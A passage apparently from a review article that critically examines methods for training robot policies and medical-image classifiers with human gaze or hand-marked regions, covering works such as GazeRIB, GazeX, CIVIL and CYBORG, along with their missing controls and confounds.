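Training minimizes the squared distance between the predicted gaze point and the human gaze point. In the end-to-end version, the policy outputs future gaze points together with arm movements, and the robot uses the predicted point to process the next image. This prediction changes the policy's next visual input, unlike the extra gaze output in GRIL, which the policy can ignore.

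The software then centers the image on the gaze point and cuts it into 20 patches, small in the middle and larger in rings toward the edge. It shrinks the larger patches to the size of the smallest, so they lose detail. Covering the same area with only small patches would take 324.

The policy generates actions by flow matching, which gradually turns random numbers *z*₀ into a sequence of 16 movements *A*. During training, the network receives a mixture (1 − *t*)*z*₀ + *tA*, along with the image features and the robot's joint angles, and learns to output the direction *A* − *z*₀. At run time, the policy starts from new random numbers and follows the predicted directions for eight steps to produce the movements.

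Using 20 patches instead of 324 cut the computation in the image encoder by 94%. A training step took 124 milliseconds with the two-stage version and 108 with the end-to-end version, down from 833. A plain grid of 20 large patches saved almost as much, so gaze's contribution has to be judged by success rates. The table shows average success rates over the six simulated tasks for policies whose image encoders were pretrained on other images.

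| Policy | Patches | Familiar scenes | With distractors | Drop under shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patches everywhere | 324 | 69.5% | 45.3% | 24.2 points |
| Large patches everywhere | 20 | 66.3% | 36.0% | 30.3 points |
| Two-stage gaze | 20 | 73.8% | 50.5% | 23.3 points |
| End-to-end gaze | 20 | 62.7% | 50.2% | 12.5 points |

Two-stage gaze scored about 5 points higher than the policy with 16 times as many patches in both conditions, so the two had similar drops. End-to-end gaze halved the drop, though it started from a lower score. The pattern was similar without prior training of the encoder, with drops of 3 points for end-to-end gaze, 19 for two-stage gaze and about 15 for both plain grids. This is some of the better evidence that a gaze method can reduce sensitivity to distractors. The scores are a little high because Chuang and colleagues tested each policy at ten points in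 training and reported the best result. On the two real tasks, the two-stage policy averaged 40% in familiar scenes and 35% with distractors, compared with 44% and 33% for small patches everywhere. With 50 trials per task and condition, those differences could easily be due to chance.

It makes sense that distractors still did harm. Chuang and colleagues put them close to the objects the robot had to handle, where the patches are small and sharp. The outer patches are coarse but not blank, so distractors there can still affect the robot, whereas a crop would remove them.

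Chuang and colleagues also didn't test a policy with random gaze or with gaze fixed on the center of the image. Center-fixed gaze would be a strong baseline because the camera arm imitates the operator's head movements, so the target may often be near the center. Sharp central patches might then provide much of the benefit without any gaze data.

### When the robot looks in the wrong place

In the test-tube pouring task, distractors cut the two-stage policy's success rate from 92% to 30%. Chuang and colleagues explain that distractors can pull the predicted gaze away from its target. Averaging over the heatmap may make this worse, because if half the weight is on the tube and half on a distractor, the average lies between them. Kim and colleagues' predictors avoid averaging by proposing eight candidate regions and choosing the most probable point.

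The end-to-end policy struggled to hang a package on a small hook, succeeding in 30% of trials, compared with 68% when the patches were small everywhere. The hook starts at the edge of the view, where the patches are too coarse to show it well, so the robot has to find the hook before it can see it clearly.

An experiment with toy apples by Kim and colleagues shows how much wrong gaze can hurt a robot's performance. The robot had to move a green apple from one of three plates to a target plate, then move a red apple from the target plate to the plate where the green one had been. By then, nothing in the image showed which plate that was. A gaze predictor with memory of earlier frames looked at the right plate in every recorded test case, while one without memory did so in 50.6% of them. In 21 trials of each version on the real robot, the one with memory picked up the red apple 14 times and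 placed it correctly every time. The one without memory picked it up 13 times and placed it correctly 7 times. Placement success therefore fell roughly in line with gaze accuracy, although some of the failures without memory came from bad timing.

Such a robot can also learn where to look without human gaze data. *EyeRobot 2.0* (Hari, Kerr and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to reward the robot for looking wherever best helped the policy predict the demonstrator's arm movements. With colorful distractors on the table, the robot's first grasp succeeded in 56 of 75 trials, compared with 35 for a policy with extra cameras on the robot's wrists and 12 for one with the same fixed stereo camera but no gaze. The gaze-directed robot completed the task in only 17 of the 75 trials, compared with 76% to 94% of trials on the same three tasks without distractors. Hari and colleagues report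 that the robot reached for the correct object when its gaze was on that object, and that most missed grasps happened when it was looking in the wrong place.

Some of this robustness comes from the researchers, who wrote a list of relevant objects for each task and let the robot choose only from that list. The reward also favors anything that helps predict the movement, even if it isn't a reason for the movement. The blurring method of Zhu and colleagues has the same problem. While handling a marker, the robot sometimes looked at a pencil pouch, apparently as a fixed reference point, because the pouch had always been roughly straight ahead in the demonstrations.

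### Gaze depends on how people control the robot

The quality of human gaze matters if a robot will act on an imitation of it. In *Where Do We Look When We Teach?*, Ishida, Matsubara and colleagues (2025) had eight people pick up cutlery and place it on or in another object in four ways: with their own hands, with a hand-held robot gripper, by moving a robot arm directly, and by leader-follower control, in which the person moves one arm and a second arm some distance away copies it. Under leader-follower control, people looked at the relevant objects least and spent more time watching the gripper.

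The researchers think this happens because the gripper isn't part of the operator's body. People can feel where their own hand is, but they have to watch a remote gripper. Reported workload rose at each step from bare hands to leader-follower control. Instructing people to look at the relevant objects made them do so more often.

Ishida and colleagues then tested how the difference affected a robot learning to pick up a fork and place it on a cup. All the robot demonstrations came from leader-follower control, and only the source of the gaze changed. For each source, they trained a gaze predictor and ran it on the demonstrations. They kept the training images clear near the predicted gaze point and blended them with abstract fractal patterns farther away. The finished policy saw ordinary images, so a wrong gaze prediction could harm it only through training. The table shows the number of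 successes in 16 trials.

| Source of gaze | Pick | Place | Pick, distractors | Place, distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gaze | 7 | 15 | 3 | 6 |
| Own hands | 12 | 16 | 11 | 13 |
| Hand-held gripper | 12 | 5 | 12 | 3 |
| Robot arm moved directly | 6 | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| Leader-follower | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Gaze from people using their own hands gave the best results overall. Its advantage was largest with distractors present, when the robot succeeded in 24 of 32 trials, against 9 without gaze. Leader-follower gaze gave far worse results than no gaze. Ishida and colleagues suggest that looking at the gripper adds no new information, because the policy already receives the robot's joint positions as an input. They add that gaze spread over several things may be harder to predict.

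The poor gaze sources serve as a kind of wrong-map control, since the training method was nearly the same each time. They show that performance depends heavily on which part of the image stays clear. But distractors did little harm to any policy trained with gaze, even poor gaze. With distractors, the policy trained on gaze from the directly moved arm fell from 16 successes in 32 to 13, while the policy without gaze fell from 22 to 9. Scrambling the background may therefore protect a policy from distractors by itself, as ordinary regularization, while good gaze keeps the fork and the cup from being scrambled too. An object detector could perhaps keep them clear equally well. The samples are also small, and no repeated training runs were reported.

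The result for leader-follower gaze is surprising because Pani and colleagues also recorded gaze during leader-follower control, and that data improved their policies. The difference is probably due largely to how each method uses gaze. In GazeAct, gaze contributed only a mild penalty. Covering everything the operator didn't look at with fractal patterns is a much stronger intervention, so errors in the gaze data do more harm.

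### Telling the robot what matters

A person can also point out the target while the robot is working. In Gaze2Act, the operator wears eye-tracking glasses and says a keyword while looking at an object. Software outlines that object in the glasses' view, compares its visual features with those of every object in the robot's view, and picks the closest match. It then tracks the match until the next keyword, so the operator can look elsewhere. The policy receives its camera image with the outline drawn on it. A code for the object's appearance and position goes directly to the part of the network that generates actions. For tasks that depend on where to grip, such as taking a hammer by its handle, the system also adds a heatmap to the image around the matching point on the object.

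Zuo and colleagues tested Gaze2Act on a humanoid robot in 15 tasks, with 50 trials each. Its average success rate was 83.5%, compared with 23.2% for the same underlying model given detailed verbal descriptions and 41.5% for the better of two methods that locate the target from words. When the operator changed the target partway through a task, Gaze2Act succeeded in 14 of 30 trials, and the two word-based methods succeeded in 4 and 5.

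These gains are much larger than those from gaze training, but the two aren't directly comparable. The operator identifies the target each time, so the robot doesn't have to learn what matters. Training also doesn't use eye tracking, because annotators mark the targets in the recordings afterward. The method assumes that people are looking at what they want when they say the keyword, though Zuo and colleagues acknowledge that gaze can drift or wander. Because the software matches objects by appearance, it should have trouble telling two identical cups apart.

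*CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) has people explain what matters as they demonstrate the task, so that the robot can later work alone. It starts from a problem much like the cup and the blue box. With existing methods, the robot sometimes learned to rely on a bowl that always stood beside the coffee cup, and couldn't make coffee once the bowl was gone.

The teacher sticks small printed markers on the important objects and names objects aloud while demonstrating. Placing the markers took under 15 seconds in the coffee task. A camera reads the position of each marker, and a segmentation model finds the objects the teacher mentioned. The software then blacks out everything else in the training images and digitally removes the markers. A network learns to extract features from these masked images. Some of the features must match the marker positions, and the rest can be anything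 that helps predict the teacher's actions.

At this stage the bowl can't influence the action, as with a crop. But the finished robot has no markers or spoken hints, so it can't mask its own images. Dai and colleagues therefore train a second network *c* on the full images *y* to reproduce the features that the first network *f* extracts from the masked images *y′*:

$$\mathcal L_{causal} = \sum \lVert f(x, y') - c(x, y)\rVert^2,$$

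where *x* is the state of the robot's joints.

In one simulated test, the demonstrations showed a red block on the left or right of a table but never in the middle. After 120 demonstrations, CIVIL picked up the block from the middle almost every time, while none of the five other methods reached 20%. On the left and right, CIVIL succeeded more than 80% of the time and the others more than 50%. These are averages over ten training runs for each method, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

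The comparison favors CIVIL, though. Its second network also learned from extra scenes with the block in random places, probably including the middle. These scenes were labeled with the block's exact position but had no demonstrated actions. The simulator also provided perfect positions and outlines, which real markers and segmentation models can't.

The second network also lacks the protection that masking provided, because it receives the whole image and its loss measures only whether its features match. If the bowl stands next to the cup in every training image, the network can again use the shortcut of inferring the cup's position from the bowl's. Extra scenes with the bowl elsewhere would discourage this, and they are easy to collect because nobody has to demonstrate the task in them.

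## Chest X-rays and other scans: learning from radiologists' eyes

Radiologists already look at images all day, so an eye tracker under the screen can record their gaze without interrupting their work, whereas recording a robot operator's gaze means arranging a demonstration. This is useful because labels for medical images are scarce. Each label takes an expert's time, and Wang, Ouyang and colleagues point out in *Follow My Eye* (2022) that a new hospital or scanner may need its own set.

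Medical classifiers are also prone to shortcuts. *Eye-gaze-guided Vision Transformer for Rectifying Shortcut Learning* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes a well-known case in which networks trained to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from one group of hospitals did very well on those hospitals' images and much worse on images from elsewhere. The networks had learned to recognize a metal token in the corner of the scan. The token was a confounder because it differed between hospitals, and some hospitals see more pneumonia than others. A radiologist looking for pneumonia has no reason to study the token, so training on gaze might teach a network to ignore it.

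### Matching a heat map to gaze

In *Follow My Eye*, two radiologists graded knee X-rays for osteoarthritis, from 0 (healthy) to 4 (severe), while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Wang and colleagues discarded gaze recorded while the radiologists seemed to be searching and kept gaze that had settled. This raised the overlap between the gaze maps and hand-drawn boxes around the abnormality from 32% to 40%.

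Their loss compares gaze with a class activation map. Call the grids from the network's last convolutional layer *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on. To score a grade *c*, the network averages each grid over the image and adds up the averages, with a weight *w* for each grid. Taking the same weighted sum at every position gives the map

$$A^c(x,y) = \sum_k w^c_k\, f_k(x,y),$$

and the average of this map over the image is exactly the score for grade *c*. That makes it a better guide to the network's evidence than GABRIL's map, which averages activations without regard to how the network uses them. It is still imperfect, because each position in a deep layer can carry information from distant parts of the image.

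If *E* is the average squared difference between this map and the gaze map, the alignment loss is

$$\mathcal L = \frac{E}{2\sigma^2} + \ln \sigma,$$

where the network learns σ during training. Wang and colleagues intended σ to absorb differences between radiologists' reading habits. For a given *E* the loss is lowest when σ² = *E*, which gives the gaze term a weight of 1/(2*E*), so the weight grows as the two maps come to agree. But one σ serves every image, so it can't discount a single odd recording. What it does do is save researchers from searching for the right loss weight, which was a delicate matter with the robot arms.

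Wang and colleagues trained three network designs on 200 to 1,000 X-rays, 100 of which had gaze maps. They tested the networks on 1,000 other X-rays, with no gaze. The gaze-trained network was more accurate in all 15 comparisons, by 0.9 to 7.1 percentage points and by 3.2 on average. (Some of these networks were very weak. With 200 training images, the largest scored 38.1% without gaze and 40.0% with it, and answering "healthy" every time would have scored 38.5%.)

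Boxes drawn by the same radiologists helped about as much as gaze, but gaze took 31% to 60% less time to collect, depending on the grade. So gaze seems to have worked here as a quick way to mark where the disease was. The scores are inconsistent, though. With 1,000 training images, the ResNet-50 network scored 61.6% without gaze and 64.9% with 100 gaze maps, but only 61.7% with 200. Another table in the paper lists 61.7% for what appears to be the same network with 100 maps, which would make the gain almost zero.

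The 15 results are consistent enough that gaze probably helped, but it's unclear why. Gaze narrowed the gap between training and validation accuracy, as any good regularizer would, and Wang and colleagues didn't train a network on wrong gaze maps for comparison. All the images came from the same osteoarthritis study, so the results also don't show whether gaze removed a shortcut.

### Hiding what the radiologist ignored

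Ma and colleagues tried to remove shortcuts directly. They used a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and computes how they relate to each other. Their version keeps the 49 of 196 patches that received the most gaze and blanks the rest. Blanking can remove useful background, so the network adds all the original patches back just before the last of its 12 layers.

They tested this on mammograms, with gaze from one radiologist, and on chest X-rays that might show a collapsed lung, with gaze from three. For comparison, they also masked images using Grad-CAM, a method that computes a heat map of important regions from a network's gradients.

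| Patches kept | Accuracy, mammograms | Accuracy, chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| All | 83.1% | 81.2% |
| 49 highest in the network's own heat map | 83.1% | 82.4% |
| 49 most viewed by the radiologist | 92.8% | 85.6% |
| 7-by-7 square around the most-viewed patch | 79.5% | 84.0% |

The second row is a partial wrong-map control because it hides the same amount of the image, but the network selects which patches to hide. This did little to improve accuracy, so the gain from gaze can't come from blanking three-quarters of the patches alone.

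The mammogram result is less impressive than it looks. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 83 images, which would make the 9.6-point gain a difference of eight images. An ordinary ResNet-50 of about the same size, trained without gaze, scored 91.6%, or one fewer correct image than the network trained with gaze. On the chest X-rays, accuracy rose with gaze, but the area under the ROC curve (ROC-AUC) did not: it was 74.5% without gaze and 74.1% with it. ROC-AUC is the chance that a network ranks a randomly chosen abnormal image above a randomly chosen normal one.

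The mask may also have revealed the answer, because the network apparently received the radiologist's gaze during testing as well as training. A radiologist who finds a mass tends to keep looking at it, so a tight cluster of surviving patches suggests that there is one. The square mask has the same shape for every image, so it can't provide this clue, and the network did worse on mammograms with it than with no mask. Ma and colleagues instead attribute the worse result to the square cutting off other places the radiologist had looked at. Testing the network on the masks alone, without the images, would help to decide between these explanations.

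Ma and colleagues offered heat maps as evidence that they had removed shortcuts. They compared the maps for all 410 mammograms by eye and judged 264 of them better with gaze. But a network that has no access to the background in most of its layers will naturally produce a heat map with less background. They didn't test the network at another hospital, or add and remove a token to see whether the diagnosis changed.

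### Using gaze at test time

*GazeGNN*, by a different group (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2023), argued that a network shouldn't have to learn where radiologists look. Radiologists search in their own ways, and even one radiologist may look at the same scan differently the second time, so there may be no standard gaze pattern for pneumonia to learn. The group preferred to give the network the gaze of whoever is reading the scan. They list Ma and colleagues' model among earlier methods that also take gaze as an input.

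GazeGNN divides a chest X-ray into patches and describes patch *i* by a list of numbers,

$$\mathbf x_i = \mathbf x_i^{(I)} + \mathbf x_i^{(T)} + \mathbf e_i,$$

where the first term encodes the patch's appearance, the second the total time the radiologist spent looking at it, and the third its position. A graph neural network then links each patch to the patches most like it and updates its description by comparing it with theirs. Adding up viewing times is much quicker than drawing a heatmap. GazeGNN took 0.35 seconds per image, against 9.2 for an earlier design that needed heatmaps.

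GazeGNN sorted X-rays into normal, heart failure and pneumonia, and was right 83.2% of the time with gaze data and 80.4% without it. These percentages fit a test set of 107 images, so gaze gave three more correct answers. Wang and colleagues also kept whichever version of the network did best on the test set, which inflates the scores. Even without gaze, GazeGNN beat the three gaze-guided methods they retrained for comparison (77.6% to 78.5%), so the graph design seems to have mattered more than the gaze.

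To test robustness, they added random noise to the test images. GazeGNN lost 2.8% of its accuracy, while a network trained with the loss from *Follow My Eye* lost 13.8%. They take this as support for their argument about variable gaze. But the noise apparently affected only the images, so GazeGNN still had clean gaze data as a second input, which the other network lacked. The two networks also had different designs, and there is no noise result for GazeGNN without gaze. Random noise is also a poor test of how a network would perform at another hospital, where the patients, scanners and corner tokens all change together.

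Gaze at test time also reveals part of the radiologist's own conclusion. *FixationFormer* (2026) describes a model that received only the sequence of fixations, not the X-ray, and still predicted the diagnosis far better than chance on two of three datasets. It failed on the third, where adding gaze to the image didn't help either. A network that infers the radiologist's conclusion from their gaze might be a useful assistant, but it hasn't learned to read X-rays any better. It also needs a radiologist and an eye tracker for every scan. *Seeing Like Radiologists* (2026) cites the lack of gaze data in ordinary practice as a reason to use gaze only in pretraining.

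### How much radiologists differ

Whether gaze varies too much to learn from depends on how closely the network has to match it. *A Human Computer Interaction Solution for Radiology Reporting* (2016) found clearly different gaze patterns among five radiologists, mainly in how long they looked at each target. In the chest X-ray task, though, all five looked mostly around the heart.

Two studies from 2026 found different levels of agreement in where readers look, and much of the difference comes from how they measured it. *Seeing Through Experts' Eyes* (Lee, Jing and colleagues, 2026) turned the gaze of five radiologists into smooth maps and found an average similarity above 0.9 between readers, where 1 means identical. *GazeRIB* (Kittisut, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) compared the areas that eight readers viewed. For two readers of the same X-ray, the area both viewed was only 41% of the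 area that either viewed. Broad, smooth maps of the chest will look alike if both readers spent most of their time on the lungs and heart, even if they stopped at different places.

One reader's gaze also varies between readings of the same image, as Wang and colleagues suspected in *GazeGNN*. In Kittisut and colleagues' data, a single reading covered about 21% of the image on average, while a reader's repeated readings of that image together covered 33%.

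Readers also disagree about what an image shows. *CheXthought* (2026) measured agreement on diagnoses using kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.75 to 0.77 for pairs of training levels that included senior radiologists and 0.70 to 0.73 for pairs made up only of trainees. Training a network to match one person's gaze may therefore teach it that person's habits and mistakes along with their expertise.

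### GazeRIB: eight readers and 80 X-rays

Kittisut and colleagues tested whether combining several readers helps. They used data from five radiologists and three trainees, who each read the same 80 chest X-rays up to nine times over about three months. The task was to grade lung disease in COVID-19 patients from 0 (normal) to 3 (severe).

GazeRIB turns each reading into a mask. A fixation *i* with duration τ (in milliseconds) and pupil diameter *p* (in millimeters) keeps a disk of the image visible, with radius

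$$r_i = 50 + \frac{\tau_i\, p_i}{10} \text{ pixels}.$$

Visibility is highest at the center of the disk and falls steadily to zero at the edge. A fixation of 300 milliseconds with a 4-millimeter pupil gives a radius of 170 pixels. The method treats longer fixations as if they lasted 300 milliseconds. It then adds up the disks, blurs the result and multiplies the X-ray by it, which blacks out everything the reader didn't look at.

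The researchers first train the whole network to grade the blacked-out images. They then freeze everything except the final classification layers (the head) and train a new head on the 80 original X-rays. This second stage adapts the network to whole images, the only kind used in testing, so the network needs no gaze data after training.

Kittisut and colleagues compared 13 training conditions: no gaze, each of the eight readers alone, and four panels. Under each condition they trained seven network designs with ten random seeds each, for a total of 910 networks. They tested the networks on a separate set of 2,897 X-rays from the same health system, Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Each time, they set aside a fifth of these X-rays to decide when to stop training. The main measure was macro F1, which combines how often the network is right when it assigns a grade with the share of that grade's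 images it finds, then averages the result over the four grades. They also tested the same networks on two outside datasets, where the task was only to separate normal from abnormal.

The first row of the table gives scores in percent, and the other rows give the change in percentage points.

| Gaze in training | Masked images | Macro F1, Emory | ROC-AUC, Emory | ROC-AUC, SIIM-FISABIO-RSNA | ROC-AUC, MIMIC-Eye |
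|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 31.15 | 64.66 | 68.8 | 67.4 |
| One reader (average of eight) | about 711 | +1.87 | +1.60 | +0.03 | −1.40 |
| Three residents | 2,120 | +5.85 | +4.70 | +1.93 | −0.45 |
| Five radiologists | 3,565 | +5.39 | +4.33 | +1.96 | −0.95 |
| Four radiologists, one resident | 3,541 | +5.33 | +4.12 | +2.39 | −0.58 |
| All eight | 5,685 | +7.47 | +5.90 | +4.24 | +0.75 |

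At Emory, every panel of readers raised macro F1 significantly, by 5.33 to 7.47 points, but no single reader did. Three readers gave 73% to 80% of the benefit of eight, depending on the measure. Kittisut and colleagues conclude that no single reader's gaze covers everything that matters, and that combining readers restores what a single reader's mask removes.

The significance tests are weaker evidence than the number of networks suggests, because all 910 networks learned from the same 80 patients and there was only one panel of each kind. The tests show that the improvement was consistent across designs and seeds, but another 80 patients or another three residents could give a different result.

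The panels' probabilities were also better calibrated. For normal versus abnormal, the average gap between the predicted probability and the actual frequency fell from 14 percentage points to between 7 and 8. However, a network that predicted the overall rate of disease for every image would have no gap, even though it couldn't tell normal images from abnormal ones. The panels did little or no better than that network on the Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities. They scored 0.085 to 0.087, and it would score 0.087.

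### Was it the gaze?

The comparison between gaze and no gaze has a serious flaw, which Kittisut and colleagues acknowledge. All the networks started from weights learned on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The no-gaze networks kept those weights and trained only a new head on the 80 X-rays, while the gaze networks first retrained every layer on thousands of masked X-rays. Only the gaze networks therefore had a chance to learn what X-rays look like. Kittisut and colleagues froze the no-gaze networks' weights because retraining a whole network on 80 images risks overfitting. Freezing them is reasonable for building a good classifier from so few images, but it makes the no-gaze networks an unfair control.

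Comparing one reader with several avoids this flaw, because all those networks retrained every layer. But several readers also supply three to eight times as many masked images. Training stopped after about six passes through the data without improvement. With 32 images per update, six passes come to roughly 130 updates for one reader and over 1,000 for all eight, so the single-reader networks may have trained less. Kittisut and colleagues reply that the five radiologists supplied 68% more images than the three residents but helped slightly less. So the number of images doesn't explain everything, but the step from 711 images to 2,120 is proportionally larger, and most of the gain appeared there.

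The radiologists' masks didn't work better than the residents'. They probably should have if the masks worked by conveying expertise, but the residents, who each had at least a year of training left, may already have looked at X-rays much as radiologists do.

Results also varied greatly with the type of network. With all eight readers, macro F1 rose by 7.8 to 14.8 points in the five convolutional networks. Of the two transformers, Swin hardly changed (38.04 to 38.09), while the vision transformer fell from 24.5 to 17.1 and got worse on all seven measures. That left it only slightly above the score of about 13 it would get by answering "severe" for every image.

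The two transformers also help to explain why gaze from a single reader seemed to help so little. Averaged over readers, one reader's gaze improved all five convolutional networks, by a mean of 4.9 points. It lowered Swin by 4.4 points and the vision transformer by 7.0, which reduced the average gain across all seven models to 1.87 points. One reader's gaze can therefore be enough to improve a convolutional network, though gaze from a panel of readers helped those networks more.

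Kittisut and colleagues suggest that 80 source images are too few for transformers, which need a lot of data. Ma and colleagues' masks helped a vision transformer, but that network received all the patches in its last layer and apparently had gaze data during testing too. The harm to transformers in GazeRIB fits the idea that much of the measured effect came from retraining a whole network on a few patients' X-rays, which some designs tolerate better than others.

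The most useful control missing from the study is random masking. Eight readers and up to nine sessions give about 71 differently masked copies of each X-ray. Blacking out random parts of an image is a standard way to augment a small dataset, and it regularizes a network without gaze data. Kittisut and colleagues could have trained networks on 71 randomly masked copies of each X-ray with the same amount of area hidden, or on masks swapped between patients. If those networks had done as well, the eye tracking would have been unnecessary.

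The closest thing to such a control is a study of knee X-rays. *Learning Better Contrastive View from Radiologist's Gaze* (Wang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) used contrastive pretraining, in which a network learns to recognize two altered copies of an image as the same image before it sees any labels. The usual alterations crop the image or blank out part of it at random. The sign of disease may fill only 4% of a knee X-ray, so a random crop can easily remove it. The researchers trained a second network on 354 gaze recordings to predict where a radiologist would look, then used its predictions to protect those places from being cropped or blanked out.

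After fine-tuning with labels, average accuracy over five amounts of labeled data was 54.3% with gaze and 51.4% with the standard random alterations. Tuning the strength of the random alterations to suit knee X-rays raised the latter to 53.4%, so about two-thirds of the apparent benefit of gaze was available without it. Accuracy was still slightly higher with gaze when labels were scarce, but not when all 5,778 training images had labels (67.1% with gaze, 67.3% without).

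### At other hospitals

Gaze should help most on the outside datasets, where a network that has learned Emory's scanners or markers would do badly. On SIIM-FISABIO-RSNA, a collection of 6,334 images from Spanish and international sources, all four panels raised ROC-AUC, by 1.93 to 4.24 points. But on 1,938 images from MIMIC-Eye, no panel differed significantly from the baseline, and the average for single readers fell by 1.40 points.

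The full panel's advantage shrank from 5.90 points at Emory to 4.24 and 0.75 elsewhere. If gaze had mainly stopped the networks from relying on shortcuts in Emory's data, its advantage should have grown elsewhere. The comparison is rough, because the Emory task had four grades and the outside tasks had two classes, so we can't properly calculate how much performance dropped between them. But the results look more like a modest general improvement in the networks, which retraining on X-rays could also produce.

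The results on MIMIC-Eye also depended on the network design. The full panel improved four of the five convolutional networks, by 0.7 to 5.4 points, and made the fifth and both transformers worse.

One radiologist's gaze raised macro F1 at Emory by 3.81 points, the most of any reader. On both outside datasets, the same radiologist ranked last of the eight, with ROC-AUC 1.55 and 2.37 points below the baseline. The reader rankings may be mostly noise, since Kittisut and colleagues didn't test the differences between individual readers and the 1.55-point fall was not significant. It's also possible that this person's gaze taught the networks something peculiar to Emory. Either way, a hospital can't choose the best radiologist to train a network on by looking at results from its own patients.

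An earlier AI model may also have influenced some of the gaze data. In up to four of the nine sessions, readers saw its output beside the X-ray. Their masks in those sessions covered about 10% of the image, half as much as in the unassisted sessions. The AI may have directed their attention, or they may have needed to search less because they had already read the same X-ray several times. Kittisut and colleagues removed the AI output from the training images but concede that it could still have affected where people looked.

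### GazeX: learning the order of inspection

A mask or a heatmap records where a radiologist looked, but not in what order. Medical students learn to check a chest X-ray in a fixed sequence, such as ABCDEF (airways, breathing, circulation, diaphragm, external structures and foreign material). Lee and colleagues built GazeX, a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model, to learn such a sequence from radiologists' gaze.

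Lee and colleagues used REFLACX, a public set of 3,032 recordings in which five radiologists dictated reports while an eye tracker followed their gaze. Each time a radiologist mentioned an abnormality, the researchers took the gaze from the previous 2.5 seconds and grouped it into clusters. They drew the clusters onto the X-ray one after another to make a short video. They then trained GazeX to locate the clusters that belong to a written finding, follow the videos, and put shuffled frames back in order. After training, GazeX could write a report and show a region for each finding.

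GazeX learned to reproduce the locations fairly well. Its cluster centers agreed with the radiologists' at 0.62 to 0.65, where 1 is perfect. One radiologist's gaze path correlated with another's at about the same level, 0.55 horizontally and 0.58 vertically, although the two statistics aren't directly comparable. When Lee and colleagues compared smoothed maps, GazeX had a similarity of 0.89 with each of two radiologists, who had 0.94 with each other. The general-purpose model that GazeX started from, trained on boxes around the same gaze clusters, matched the radiologists less well, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.37, compared with 0.63 in both directions for GazeX.

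Much of this agreement could come from anatomy. All five radiologists spent most of their time on the middle of the chest, so even a fixed map of the lungs and heart might score well, and Lee and colleagues don't report one as a baseline. A model could also guess much about a finding's location from its name. Fluid around the lungs collects at the bottom in an upright patient, so a model could point there whenever it writes "pleural effusion", without examining the image. In one of the two agreement tests, GazeX received the correct findings in writing and only had to locate them.

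The order it learned may differ from the order in which radiologists search. The gaze data comes from the seconds before each spoken finding, so the videos follow the order of dictation. They leave out a radiologist's first sweep over the image unless it falls just before a mention. They also leave out most of the time spent checking places that turned out to be normal, and those checks are the main purpose of a routine like ABCDEF.

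It's also unclear how regular radiologists' search patterns are. *Visual Search Patterns in 3D Pancreatic Imaging* (2026) tracked two radiologists as they read pancreas scans. Both examined all the major parts of the pancreas, but in no consistent order from case to case. That may be specific to three-dimensional scans, where the reader scrolls through many slices. For chest X-rays, *Interpreting Radiologist's Intention from Eye Movements in Chest X-ray Diagnosis* (2025) describes a model that assigns a diagnostic purpose to every fixation, though the paper acknowledges that some, especially early ones, may not have a specific purpose.

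The sequence training seemed to help with the reports. When Lee and colleagues removed the video task or the reordering task, GazeX identified findings less accurately, and the drop was larger than when they removed the task of locating clusters. But each removal also took away a large amount of training on X-rays paired with text. Training on videos with gaze from a different patient's X-ray would have kept the amount of training the same and tested whether the gaze itself mattered.

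Lee and colleagues present the regions as evidence that a radiologist can check. A radiologist can look at a region and decide whether the finding is there, which is useful even if the model reached its answer some other way. But this doesn't show whether the model used that region. A simple test would be to black out the region and generate a new report. If GazeX still reports fluid at the base of the left lung when that part of the image is gone, the finding did not depend on the region it displayed. Lee and colleagues don't report such a test, and they have yet to measure whether GazeX helps radiologists miss fewer findings.

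## Regions marked by hand: fake faces and medical scans

A group at the University of Notre Dame reported that training networks on regions people had marked by hand made them much better at spotting fake faces from unfamiliar sources. A group at the Mila institute in Montreal found that training on experts' marks could help a network cope with changed conditions, but that the networks that coped best weren't the ones whose attention maps matched the marks.

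### Marking what looks fake

Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2021), in *CYBORG*, showed 363 online workers pairs of faces, one real and one computer-generated. The workers chose which face was real and highlighted the regions that supported their choice. They were right about 69% of the time. In an earlier experiment with the same design but no marking, people did no better than chance, so having to mark regions may have made the workers look more carefully.

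Boyd and colleagues kept the marks that went with correct answers and averaged them into one map per image, which left 1,821 training images. As in *Follow My Eye*, the loss compares the human map *H* with the network's class activation map *A*:

$$\mathcal L = (1-\alpha)\,\lVert H - A\rVert^2 - \alpha \ln p(y),$$

where *p*(*y*) is the probability the network gives to the right answer and α is 0.5. Both maps run from 0 to 1, so the loss compares the relative importance of places and ignores how strongly the network responds overall.

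The test set had 100,000 real photographs and 600,000 fakes from six generators. The paper describes all six as unseen, but one of them, StyleGAN2, also supplied about half of the fake faces the workers marked. The real photographs did come from new collections, so a network that had learned some quirk of the training photographs would fail on them too.

All four network designs did better with the marks. Training without marks on seven times as many images did not close the gap, and two of the designs got worse with the extra data. The extra images came from the same sources as the originals and presumably repeated the same accidental cues, so this result is not very surprising. Images from a wider range of generators would have been a harder test.

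### Three tasks and three kinds of wrong map

*Training Better Deep Learning Models Using Human Saliency* (Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to fake or altered irises and to chest X-rays. The X-ray maps came from radiologists' gaze, so only the iris and face tasks test hand-marked regions. The X-ray test images came from the same database as the training images, so that task tests ordinary accuracy. Networks trained without human maps needed 2.4 to 2.6 times as much data to match those trained with them on irises, and 5.3 to 6.1 times as much on X-rays. On faces, they did not catch up even with ten times as much data.

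This time the researchers also trained networks on wrong maps. The table gives ROC-AUC, where 0.5 is chance, averaged over three network designs with ten training runs each.

| Map used in training | Fake faces | Iris attacks | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.536 | 0.881 | 0.735 |
| Human map | 0.696 | 0.922 | 0.757 |
| Outline of the face, iris or chest | 0.587 | 0.897 | 0.741 |
| Outlines of eyes, nose, mouth and so on | 0.661 | | |
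| Random noise | 0.611 | 0.888 | 0.716 |
| Inverted human map | 0.559 | 0.825 | 0.498 |
| Fixed blob in the center | 0.729 | 0.863 | 0.734 |

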